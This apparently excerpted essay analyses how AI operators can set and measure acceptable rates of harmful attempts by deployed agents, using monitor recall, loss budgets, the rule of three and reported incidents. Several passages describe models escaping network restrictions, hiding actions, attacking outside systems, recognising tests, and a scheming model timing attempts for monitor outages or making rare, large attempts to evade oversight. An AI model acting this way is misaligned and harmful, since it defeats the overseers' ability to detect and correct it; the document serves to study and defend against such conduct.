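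The result also depends on the company actually stopping when it catches an attempt. If it investigates, restarts the same model and stops again at the next catch, it takes the 5.3% risk each time. After ten rounds, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. Staff may also be tempted to dismiss a caught attempt as an honest mistake and let the agents continue. If they do this half the time, only 45% of attempts end the deployment, and the chance that an attempt succeeds before the deployment ends rises to 10%. The company's response plan should define what stopping involves, but the calculation assumes that every copy of the model stops at once.

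### Attempts that come together

Stopping after the first caught attempt works only if there is time to stop before the next one. Suppose a faulty update to the agents' instructions leads them to make 100 attempts within a few minutes, before anyone reacts. The monitors would block about 90 of them, and on average five would succeed. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

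A slow reaction can do as much damage as a sudden burst of attempts. At a 1% attempt rate, the company's agents would make 100 attempts in just under four days. If the alerts went to someone who was away for a long weekend, the company would be almost as exposed as if it had no policy of stopping. Even ten attempts before anyone reacts would raise the chance of a success to 40%.

The 99.4% figure assumes that the 100 attempts succeed or fail independently. If every copy tried the same thing against the same monitor, they might all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success could be as low as 5%. An operator shouldn't count on that lower figure, because small differences between tasks would give the agents many slightly different chances to succeed.

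The formula for the acceptable rate can also underestimate risk when attempts come in bursts. Suppose a burst of 100 attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the agents otherwise make no attempts. In almost every year, the company would observe an attempt rate of zero, and the formula would give a risk of zero. The true risk is about 0.1% a year, ten times the limit.

If the company somehow knew that the long-run average was one attempt every ten years, the formula would give 0.5%. This is about five times too high, because the formula treats attempts as spread out over time when they actually come in bursts. Neither answer is much use. For a failure of this kind, the company needs to keep the chance of a burst below about 1 in 10,000 a year, or be able to halt all its agents after the first few attempts.

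Safeguards can also fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts and their mistakes are independent, 1% of attempts get past both. That figure could be as high as 10% if the monitors have the same blind spots, perhaps because both use the same underlying model. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. An AI operator who followed the same rule would not multiply the two miss rates until tests had shown that the monitors' mistakes are independent.

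### A model that waits for its best opportunity

The calculations so far also use the same value of *u* for every attempt. This is reasonable for mistakes, but not for a model that intends harm and can choose when to act.

Suppose the company's monitor is down for maintenance for about nine hours a year, which affects one task in 1,000. During those hours, 90% of attempts would succeed, and somebody would happen to notice and stop 5%. The outage raises the average success probability only from 5% to about 5.1%. If the model makes attempts at random, the company can ignore the difference.

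If the model waits for the outage, *u* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.05 when it acts, so it has about a 95% chance of succeeding before it is caught. Stopping at the first catch gives almost no protection, because there are no earlier attempts for the company to catch. If there is a 10% chance that the model would behave this way, the overall risk is about 9.5%, compared with 0.5% for a model that acts at random.

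Aircraft manufacturers face a milder version of this problem, since some failures are dangerous only during takeoff or landing. The FAA requires the aircraft to meet the standard during the phase in which the failure matters, and doesn't let the manufacturer average the risk over the whole flight. For the same reason, an AI operator concerned about deliberate sabotage should use the highest value of *u* that the model could find and exploit. With *u* at 0.90, the acceptable rate in the example falls to one attempt in about 9,000 years.

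It is uncertain how well current models could time an attempt. A model would have to recognise when oversight was weak, and it might be wrong. Waiting is also risky, since the company might replace the model before a good opportunity arrived. But a model that can tell a test from real use may not find it much harder to notice that a monitor has stopped responding. Operators should have evidence that a model's timing is poor before they rely on that.

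The possibility that a model might wait for a weak moment changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the company improves its monitor so that only 1% of attempts succeed in normal hours. This greatly reduces the risk from mistakes and clumsy sabotage, but not the risk from a model that waits for the outage. Withdrawing the agents' dangerous permissions whenever the monitor is down would bring that risk back to about 5.3%, provided the company has no other weak moments.

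Like the rule about engine failure on takeoff, that measure assumes the attempt will come at the worst time. Touzet and colleagues warn that guarantees of this sort are hard to give for AI, because nobody fully understands how the models work. But a check that removes permissions during an outage is ordinary software, so engineers can verify it without understanding the model.

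## Setting the acceptable rate when harm accumulates

When harm builds up over many actions, the operator needs to limit the total loss rather than the chance of a single disaster. It can do this with a loss budget, *B*, the most it is willing to lose to successful attempts in an average year. Setting the expected yearly loss, *N* × *a* × *u* × *L*, equal to *B* and solving for *a* gives the acceptable rate:

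**acceptable *a* = *B* / (*N* × *u* × *L*)**

The hypothetical company's agents handle 1,000,000 refunds a year, 5% of their attempts succeed, and each success costs $200. If the company budgets $100,000 a year for these losses, the acceptable attempt rate is 100,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 200), or 1%.

If one success would be catastrophic, the same company with the same defences can accept a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5 million times lower. *N* and *u* are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the number of successes the company can accept, which is 500 a year at $200 each but only one catastrophe every 10,000 years.

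The budget formula would also give 2 × 10⁻⁹ if the company valued the catastrophe at $1 billion, which is 5 million times $200. But the budget would then be a poor guide to the loss in any one year, because the company would lose nothing in almost every year and $1 billion in a very rare one. If the company instead expects 500 small, independent losses a year, its yearly loss will be between about $91,000 and $109,000 in 19 years out of 20.

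Mistakes in the estimates are also easier to survive. If *u* turns out to be 20% rather than 5%, the company will lose $400,000 a year instead of $100,000, but it should see the extra losses in its accounts within weeks. If a company makes the same mistake about a catastrophic failure, it may not find out until the catastrophe happens.

European payment rules already use a sliding scale of this kind. Banks normally have to check a customer's identity in two ways, but they can skip this for low-risk payments if their fraud rate is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) lists the highest fraud rates for remote card payments:

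| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate | Rate × payment |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The first two rows allow a similar expected loss on the largest payment, as a fixed budget would, while the third is stricter. An AI operator could use the same approach and let agents issue larger refunds without approval only after their attempt rate has fallen.

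According to the European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a bank must calculate its fraud rate over all its remote card payments, whatever their size. This prevents a bank from qualifying for an exemption based on a low rate in just one size band. But an overall rate could hide an AI model that behaves well on small refunds and badly on large ones, so its operator should also check the large ones separately.

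### Why the best rate is above zero

A loss budget may look like an admission of failure, but economists have long argued that some wrongdoing costs more to prevent than to tolerate. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked "how many offenses should be permitted" and answered by adding up three costs:

**social loss = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O***

*O* is the number of offences and *D* is the net damage they do. *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with the probability of conviction, *p*. The last term is the cost of punishment, where *f* is what each punishment costs the offender and *b* converts this into a cost to society. *b* is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and more than one for prison.

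The best policy minimises the sum of the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Society could reduce offences almost at will by convicting nearly every offender and punishing them harshly, but conviction and punishment would eventually cost more than the damage they prevented. Becker also shows that the more damage each offence does, the fewer offences society should tolerate.

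An AI operator can't fine a model, so it mainly has to balance damage against the cost of checking. Suppose the refund company's agents make 10,000 attempts a year and the company can choose between four levels of monitoring and audit. The costs here are invented:

| Attempts that succeed | Yearly cost of checks | Total cost at $200 per success | Total cost at $2,000 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
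| 10% | $20,000 | $220,000 | $2,020,000 |
| 5% | $60,000 | **$160,000** | $1,060,000 |
| 2.5% | $140,000 | $190,000 | $640,000 |
| 1% | $400,000 | $420,000 | **$600,000** |

If each successful attempt costs the company $200, it does best by letting 5% of attempts succeed, because halving that share would cost another $80,000 and save only $50,000. If each success costs $2,000, the company should pay for the strictest checks. A sensible loss budget is the amount the company still loses when better checks would cost more than they save, which is $100,000 in the $200 case.

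Checks also have costs outside the security budget. McKenzie points out that a shop could defeat many international fraud gangs by requiring a firm handshake from every customer, but it would also lose everyone who lives too far away to visit. The equivalent for the refund company is to have a person approve every refund. At one minute each, approvals would take almost 17,000 hours a year. At $30 an hour, they would cost $500,000 and prevent at most $100,000 of losses, and every honest customer would wait longer.

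The argument works best when whoever sets the budget also bears the loss. McKenzie explains that in the United States, the loss from a stolen card typically passes from the cardholder to the bank, then to the payment processor, and usually ends with the merchant. The merchant also loses the sale if checks put off an honest customer, so it has good reason to weigh fraud losses against lost sales. But McKenzie warns that with identity theft, companies can take risks at other people's expense, and sees a role for regulation. If the refund company's agents wrongly refused refunds, the customers would lose the money. The company should include those losses in *L*, or the formula will give a rate that is too high.

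### Copies that change together

The comparison with fraud and crime fails in one important respect, because copies of one model can all change their behavior at once. Thieves are separate people with different skills and plans, so the total they steal changes fairly slowly.

Insurers already worry about accumulated losses from AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from a reinsurance firm, which finds such losses hard to model with existing methods.

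The refund company expects to lose an average of $274 a day. If a faulty update led the agents to misuse every refund, and 5% of attempts still succeeded, the expected loss would rise to $27,400 a day and use up the year's budget in less than four days. If the monitor also failed to detect the new behaviour, the loss could reach the full daily exposure of $548,000. A 1% attempt rate is therefore acceptable only if the company can also survive the largest loss its agents could cause before someone stops them.

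In Becker's model of deterrence, people commit fewer offences when they are more likely to be convicted. A deployed AI model, however, may make just as many attempts after the operator improves its monitor, unless the operator also retrains or replaces the model.

A model that did respond to the risk of detection might not become safer. Stigler (1974) observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that each further offence raises a criminal's chance of getting caught, which gives professional criminals a strong reason to commit a few large crimes instead of many small ones. A model that intended harm would have the same reason. An operator that monitors total harm should therefore also keep a firm limit on the size of each action, or the model may switch from many small attempts to one large one.

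### Whether retraining reduces the loss

The attempt rate has been held constant so far, but a developer can reduce it by retraining the model on its recent decisions. Christiano argues that in a low-stakes setting this limits the total loss, relative to an aligned model, to order ρ*k*√*T*, where *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is again the most damage one decision can do, and *k* is the latency.

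Christiano divides the total loss among single decisions. The loss from each decision is the gap between the system's choice and the aligned model's choice, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. Retraining on the decisions that arise narrows these gaps. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts, and each mistake in the meantime does little harm. For some kinds of training, mathematicians have proved that the sum of the gaps grows no faster than √*T*.

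The total loss can therefore keep growing while the average loss per decision falls. When the number of decisions quadruples, the bound on the total only doubles, so the bound on the average halves.

The bound has a hidden constant. Taking that as 1 and ρ as $200 shows how much the latency matters:

| Latency | *k* | Bound on average loss after 1 million refunds | After 4 million refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
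| One refund | 1 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| 1 hour | 114 | $22.80 | $11.40 |
| 1 day | 2,740 | $548 | $274 |

The last row is useless because no refund can lose more than $200. The bound is informative only when *T* is larger than *k*², which takes about 7.5 million refunds, or seven and a half years, with a latency of one day and almost 7,000 years with a latency of 30 days. Actual losses should be far below this worst case, but the company can't use the bound to set its budget. Christiano's result is better understood as a reason to expect losses to shrink if retraining is quick.

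The proof also assumes a convex loss function, which roughly means that the error has the shape of a single bowl, so going downhill always leads toward the best solution. Neural networks break this assumption because their error has a much more complicated shape. Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because imperfect training would also hold back the aligned model used for comparison, and because the experiments Christiano knew of were broadly consistent with the theory. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that a similar result holds.

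The proof further assumes that the developer can score each decision perfectly, including its distant consequences. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this.

A falling average also does not protect against catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that ordinary guarantees of this type allow any number of harmful mistakes, as long as the average loss goes to zero. For irreparable harm, they multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision instead of adding up losses.

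Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% on the first decision and falls in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the decision's number in the sequence. On the 10,000th decision it is 0.01%. The average chance per decision is falling toward zero, but the chance that a catastrophe has happened by that point is about 86%. After a million decisions, it is almost 100%.

Some measures of learning hide permanent harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes one that scores an agent only on whether it does as well as possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a permanent "Hell", where every action is equally bad, gets a perfect score from then on.

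Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can do better by asking a mentor for help. Under their assumptions, both the added chance of catastrophe and the share of decisions that need help fall to zero over time. These assumptions are demanding, because the mentor's behaviour has to be learnable and an action that is safe in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones.

### Harm that takes many steps

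Some harm requires a long series of actions, each of which gives the operator another chance to notice, so even a weak monitor can be useful. If it has an independent 20% chance of catching each step, the chance that a twenty-step plan goes unnoticed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. On average, the first catch comes at the fifth step.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can complete if each step may fail. When the chance of failure per step is small, halving it roughly doubles the length of task the agent can finish with the same probability. Getting caught is one way a harmful plan can fail, so if each step has a 20% chance of being caught, the plan has an even chance of getting through about three steps. That rises to between six and seven steps at 10%, and to about 69 at 1%.

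The 1.2% figure holds only if the operator stops the whole plan at the first catch. If the monitor only blocks the suspicious step and lets the agent try again, the agent will complete its twenty steps after about 25 tries on average. The operator also has to find and reverse the earlier steps that went unnoticed, in case another copy continues from them.

The figure also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of plan at all, the chance that the plan goes unnoticed rises from 1.2% to about 11%. Adding more steps would barely reduce it.

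Long tasks also give the monitor more chances to raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, it will flag about 18% of honest twenty-step tasks. A company that stopped work for every flag would soon be under pressure to ignore them. It could instead require a second, more careful check before stopping, though that would lower the catch probability if the second check cleared some real attempts.

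### Harm that reviewers can't recognise

All these calculations assume that somebody can recognise the harm on inspection. A wrong refund shows up in the accounts, but slightly worse safety research may look like ordinary research. Anthropic treats this kind of diffuse underperformance as one of the main ways its models could cause harm.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such work is hard to check even if the model isn't trying to sabotage it. Many tasks in alignment research lack clear standards of success, and human judgement on them is unreliable in systematic ways. One example is deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one. A model that learns from human approval on these tasks learns to produce what people approve of, so its remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

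Take a hypothetical model that makes faults in 10% of its research results. Half are obvious and half are subtle, and reviewers find 95% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. The developer then retrains the model on the reviewers' verdicts:

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| After, if most obvious faults disappear | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
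| After, if most obvious faults become subtle | 0.5% | 9.5% | 10% | 1.4% |

The measured rate falls sharply in both cases, but in the second the research is no better than before. The developer would have trouble telling the two cases apart, and a larger sample wouldn't help because the reviewers would miss the same faults in it. The argument about retraining fails for a similar reason. If reviewers' approval is the training signal, the bound limits how much approval the model loses, while the hidden harm can continue at the same rate throughout the deployment.

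Combining many results can be misleading if they share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe. Suppose each paper would have a 50% chance of reaching that conclusion even if the model were dangerous. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong would be about 1 in 1,000. If they all depended on one mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 50%. Research agents that run on the same model are likely to share such assumptions.

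Other sciences often correct errors of this kind eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers can't rely on this process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead them to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Many small faults could then contribute to a single catastrophe.

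An operator can estimate what share of faults its reviewers miss by testing them on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest finished research projects that the model hasn't seen, and problems that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. If reviewers find only a fifth of the faults in these tasks, the operator could multiply its measured rate by five. This correction is rough, since faults in new research may be harder to find than those in the test. Without such a check, the operator has no sound basis for calling any measured rate acceptable.

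### When harm grows faster than the rate falls

A falling attempt rate can mislead an operator even when it is measured accurately. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but the harm from each instance has no upper limit, because more capable models can do more damage. They suggest multiplying the rate by the harm per instance. If that harm grows fast enough, the product can increase without limit even as the rate falls.

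Suppose the refund company moves to a new model that makes half as many attempts, but each success does three times as much harm. Expected harm rises by half, from $100,000 to $150,000 a year. If the same thing happened with each of the next four models, the attempt rate would fall to about 0.03%, but the expected loss would rise to about $760,000 a year.

Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, yet judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. It also quotes Anthropic's comparison with a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice.

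Greater capability doesn't necessarily raise *L*. As long as the payment software rejects refunds above $200, a more capable model can't cost the company more than that on a single refund. But the company might see the attempt rate fall to 0.5% and respond by raising the new model's limit to $600. If each success then costs $600, the acceptable rate drops from 1% to 0.33%, and the new model exceeds it despite making half as many attempts as its predecessor. If the company also gives the model twice as many refunds to handle, the acceptable rate falls to 0.17%. The company should recalculate the acceptable rate before making either change.

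## Measuring how often a model attempts harm

An operator that has set an acceptable attempt rate must then check whether its model stays below it. This is fairly easy when harm accumulates over many attempts and the acceptable rate is about 1%, because attempts that common turn up within hours. It is much harder when one success would be catastrophic, because the operator has to show that attempts almost never happen.

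### What to count

A blocked attempt counts towards the attempt rate, and a task in which the agent tried five times counts once.

Published figures often give the rate per completion (a single response from the model) or per transcript (the record of one session) rather than per task. The choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the refund company finds five attempts in a year. Its agents carried out 1,000,000 tasks that year, with 100 completions each, and only 1,000 of the tasks gave an agent any chance to do serious harm.

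| Denominator | Number in the year | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 100 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Tasks | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Tasks with a real opportunity | 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

The rate per task is the right one to compare with an acceptable rate per task. The rate per opportunity is better for predicting the number of attempts if the work changes. For example, if the company gives its agents dangerous permissions in 10,000 tasks next year instead of 1,000, it should expect about 50 attempts rather than five. The rate per completion is the least useful, because it falls whenever a model starts working in smaller steps.

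The measured rate also depends on whether failed attempts are counted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet in about 0.05% of its training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. Counting only successes would have made the rate about five times too low. Most operators wouldn't call these attempts at serious harm, since the model only downloaded data that helped it cheat on the assigned task, but the same gap can arise with worse behaviour.

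### What the monitor misses

Operators rarely read every transcript, so their counts depend on what their monitors find. If a monitor reads half of all tasks and flags 80% of the attempts in them, and human reviewers recognise 90% of those, the operator finds only 36% of attempts. An operator that found ten attempts would therefore estimate that there were about 28 in total.

A monitor's recall is the share of attempts it finds. An operator can estimate the total number of attempts by dividing the number found by recall, but only if the recall is known, and it differs greatly between kinds of attempt. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that its main monitor flagged 92% to 100% of a set of artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour, depending on the version. It flagged almost none of the transcripts that used the best strategy an outside tester had devised.

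False alarms distort the count in the other direction. The same monitor flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If one item in 500,000 were a real attempt, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for each real attempt. Anthropic uses a second stage to discard most of the flags, but it can also discard real cases. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. With only five transcripts, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In real use, the second stage also did not pass on two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

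A second source of reports can help estimate how many attempts a monitor misses. Suppose the monitor finds 20 attempts, staff independently report 15, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 15 attempts that staff reported, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all attempts, there were about 25 in total. This estimate will be too low if staff also tend to miss the attempts that the monitor misses.

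When attempts are common, auditing more tasks can make the remaining uncertainty manageable. Suppose the refund company audits 2,000 randomly chosen tasks, finds 12 attempts, and knows that its auditors find 80% of attempts. Its best estimate of the attempt rate is 0.75%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.4% to 1.3%, so the company can't yet be confident that it meets its 1% limit. If it audits 8,000 tasks and finds attempts at the same rate, the top of the range falls just below 1%.

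### When the count is zero

A clean record doesn't prove that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *a*, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *a*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *a* gives the "rule of three":

**95% upper limit on *a* ≈ 3 / *n***

If the monitor finds only some attempts, the limit is higher:

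**95% upper limit on *a* ≈ 3 / (*n* × recall)**

The refund company needs 300 clean tasks to show that its attempt rate is below 1%, and its agents complete that many in less than three hours. It needs 1.5 billion to show that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, the target calculated earlier for a catastrophic failure. At 1,000,000 tasks a year, that would take 1,500 years, or almost 1,900 with a recall of 80%. With a recall of zero, no number of clean tasks would be enough.

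If the company restricts permissions so that only 1,000 tasks a year are dangerous, the acceptable rate for those tasks rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the company needs only 1.5 million clean dangerous tasks. Collecting them from real work would still take 1,500 years, no less than without the restriction. But 1.5 million tasks is few enough to simulate, so restricting permissions makes testing much cheaper if the model behaves in simulations as it does in real work.

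Butler and Finelli (1993) reached similar conclusions about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation requires failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 34 years for 10,000 of them. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several different programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes the programs fail independently, and proving that would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

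*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It shows that if a program has run for some period without failing, and there is no other strong evidence about it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about 50%. After a million clean tasks, the refund company would have about an even chance of an attempt in the next million. To reduce the chance of an attempt in the coming year to 0.2%, which is roughly what its limit allows, it would need about 500 million clean tasks, or 500 years of work. This is less than 1.5 billion because it relies on the most likely behaviour rather than a 95% limit.

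These calculations also assume that the model and its work stay the same. A company that replaces its model every few months has to start counting again each time, unless it has good reason to think the new model behaves like the old one.

The independence assumption also fails if attempts come in bursts. If a faulty update could make thousands of agents misbehave together, each update counts as one trial, rather than each task. After ten harmless updates, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one causes a burst would be about 26%, even if the agents had completed millions of tasks without an attempt in between.

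### Rates from real use

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, mostly for early versions, show what a developer can measure by monitoring its own staff's use of a model:

| Behaviour | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
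| Dishonesty about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential information on webpages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |

A rate of 0.0002% is one in 500,000 completions. If a task takes 100 completions, that could mean one task in 5,000, or 200 tasks a year at the refund company. Anthropic also says that its monitors found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. This doesn't contradict the figure per completion, but a reader can't convert one into the other, because both are upper limits and they cover somewhat different behaviour.

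These figures include only what the monitors found, so the true rates could be higher. They also cover only the work that Anthropic's staff gave the model, and the company warns that cover-ups might be more common in other settings. It found no clear cases of cover-ups in the final version.

Even so, Anthropic's testing of an early version missed its most worrying behaviour. Anthropic tested the version for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff, and found no evidence of consistent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, and staff eventually recorded a few dozen significant incidents. Anthropic says the test missed this behaviour partly because it was rare and because very long sessions are hard to simulate. A short test can easily miss rare behaviour, since something that appears in one session in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of showing up in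 1,000 sessions.

### One run in 69 million

The largest published search for serious incidents followed the 2026 security exercises in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were told to hack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access that the search had left out. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which better detection within the original 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have found.

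Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from security work, other evaluations, training and elsewhere. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs, because one model attacked the same company in four separate runs of one exercise. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly seven times the acceptable rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the refund example. Even if the scan had found nothing, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of one in 160 million, about three times the acceptable rate.

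The figure of one in 69 million is also probably lower than the true rate of attempts per task. The search was for cases as serious as the known break-ins, so it may have missed attempts that a properly isolated system had stopped. It started from signs of internet access, so it would not have found a model that quietly damaged code on an internal machine. Some of the transcripts came from subagents, which another agent starts to do part of a task, so there were probably fewer tasks than transcripts.

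The rate is much higher with a narrower denominator. The three incidents reported in July consisted of six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. That is almost 3,000 times the rate in the wider search, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts in that search gave a model little or no opportunity to do the same thing.

### Why a replica gives 80%

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that reproduced the worst behaviour from the incidents. The only way to complete the task was to go outside its permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

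Both 82% and one in 69 million can be true because they answer different questions. The chance of an attempt in an ordinary task is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, *q*, times the chance that the model makes an attempt when it does, *p*:

***a* = *q* × *p***

If *p* is 82% and *a* is one in 69 million, *q* is about one in 56 million. This is only an illustration, because the seven runs involved four different models and the simulation was not an exact copy of the incidents. But it shows how a model can have a very good overall record and still behave very badly in a situation it has rarely met.

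The refund company's risk would depend heavily on how often its own work created such situations:

| Share of tasks with such a situation | Expected attempts with Mythos 5 | Expected attempts with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 56 million | One every 69 years | One every 180 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.8 a year | 0.3 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 820 a year | 310 a year |

For a diffuse failure, the company should normally use the attempt rate from its own real work, because it wants to know the total harm across those tasks. It can keep using that rate as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. For a concentrated failure, it should start with the attempt rate in the dangerous situation and ask how common that situation could become. A configuration error can raise that frequency, *q*, overnight for every copy of the model, and the company could not predict this from past records.

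The rate in a dangerous situation is also the better one for choosing between models, provided the test resembles the company's work, because results from one test don't necessarily carry over to another. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5.1 tried to get out in 0% of runs, although it had taken severe actions in 33% of the hacking exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of the coding runs and took severe actions in 27% of the hacking exercises.

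Anthropic advises caution about the absolute figures. The automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the test conditions arise in real use.

### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness is that the models identified the replica as fake. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its written reasoning described some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as a simulation, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the systems as real and the people as bots or actors. Here, suspecting a test seems to have made harmful actions more likely.

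Researchers more often worry about the opposite effect, in which a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found evidence of it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and apply principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information or breaking a rule. Across a range of tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

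The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test than when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that test awareness explained part of the roughly thirtyfold fall. An operator would be unwise to assume that the rate in real use had fallen by the same factor. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions in a million similar situations, though many of them would be too minor to count as attempts at serious harm.

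A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written descriptions, although the tool can invent details. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Such signs appeared in 7.6% of individual test responses, but in only about 0.3% of responses in a sample of real coding sessions.

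If the 29% of tests that the model suspected were spread evenly across scenarios, and it behaved perfectly in all of them, the real attempt rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one, which is a minor correction. But Anthropic found that suspicion was particularly common in some scenarios, including those about shutting the model down and those that gave it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. If a model recognised every test that offered a chance of catastrophe, the measured rate could be zero whatever the real rate was.

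Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model became somewhat more willing to help people misuse it but showed little change in deception or power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring, though nobody has shown that the technique would expose a model hiding more serious tendencies.

A model could also try to pass tests by misbehaving so rarely that testers would probably miss it. Anthropic asked three models to take a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled each 4,000 times, so a model that followed the instruction would have taken the action about 40 times. When the models had no obvious source of randomness and no suggested method, none of them took it. For now, a low attempt rate therefore seems more likely to mean that a model rarely meets the situations in which it attempts harm than that it deliberately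 limits how often it does so.

Test awareness limits what the refund company could learn from 1.5 million simulated dangerous tasks. Monitoring real work largely avoids this problem, so Anthropic relies on it as the main safeguard against misleading tests. But the dangerous situation may never arise in real work. In one exercise, Anthropic audited a model that its researchers had trained to insert flaws into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit did not detect the problem, although the company's monitors could recognise the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

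### Rates too low to observe

One way to estimate the chance of an event without waiting for it to happen is to get more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the chance that each prompt will produce a bad response, rather than recording one response as good or bad. A prompt that produces a safe response in one test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one.

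They found that the chance for the riskiest prompt grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of prompts, the relationship is roughly

**−log *p* = *C* / *n*^β**

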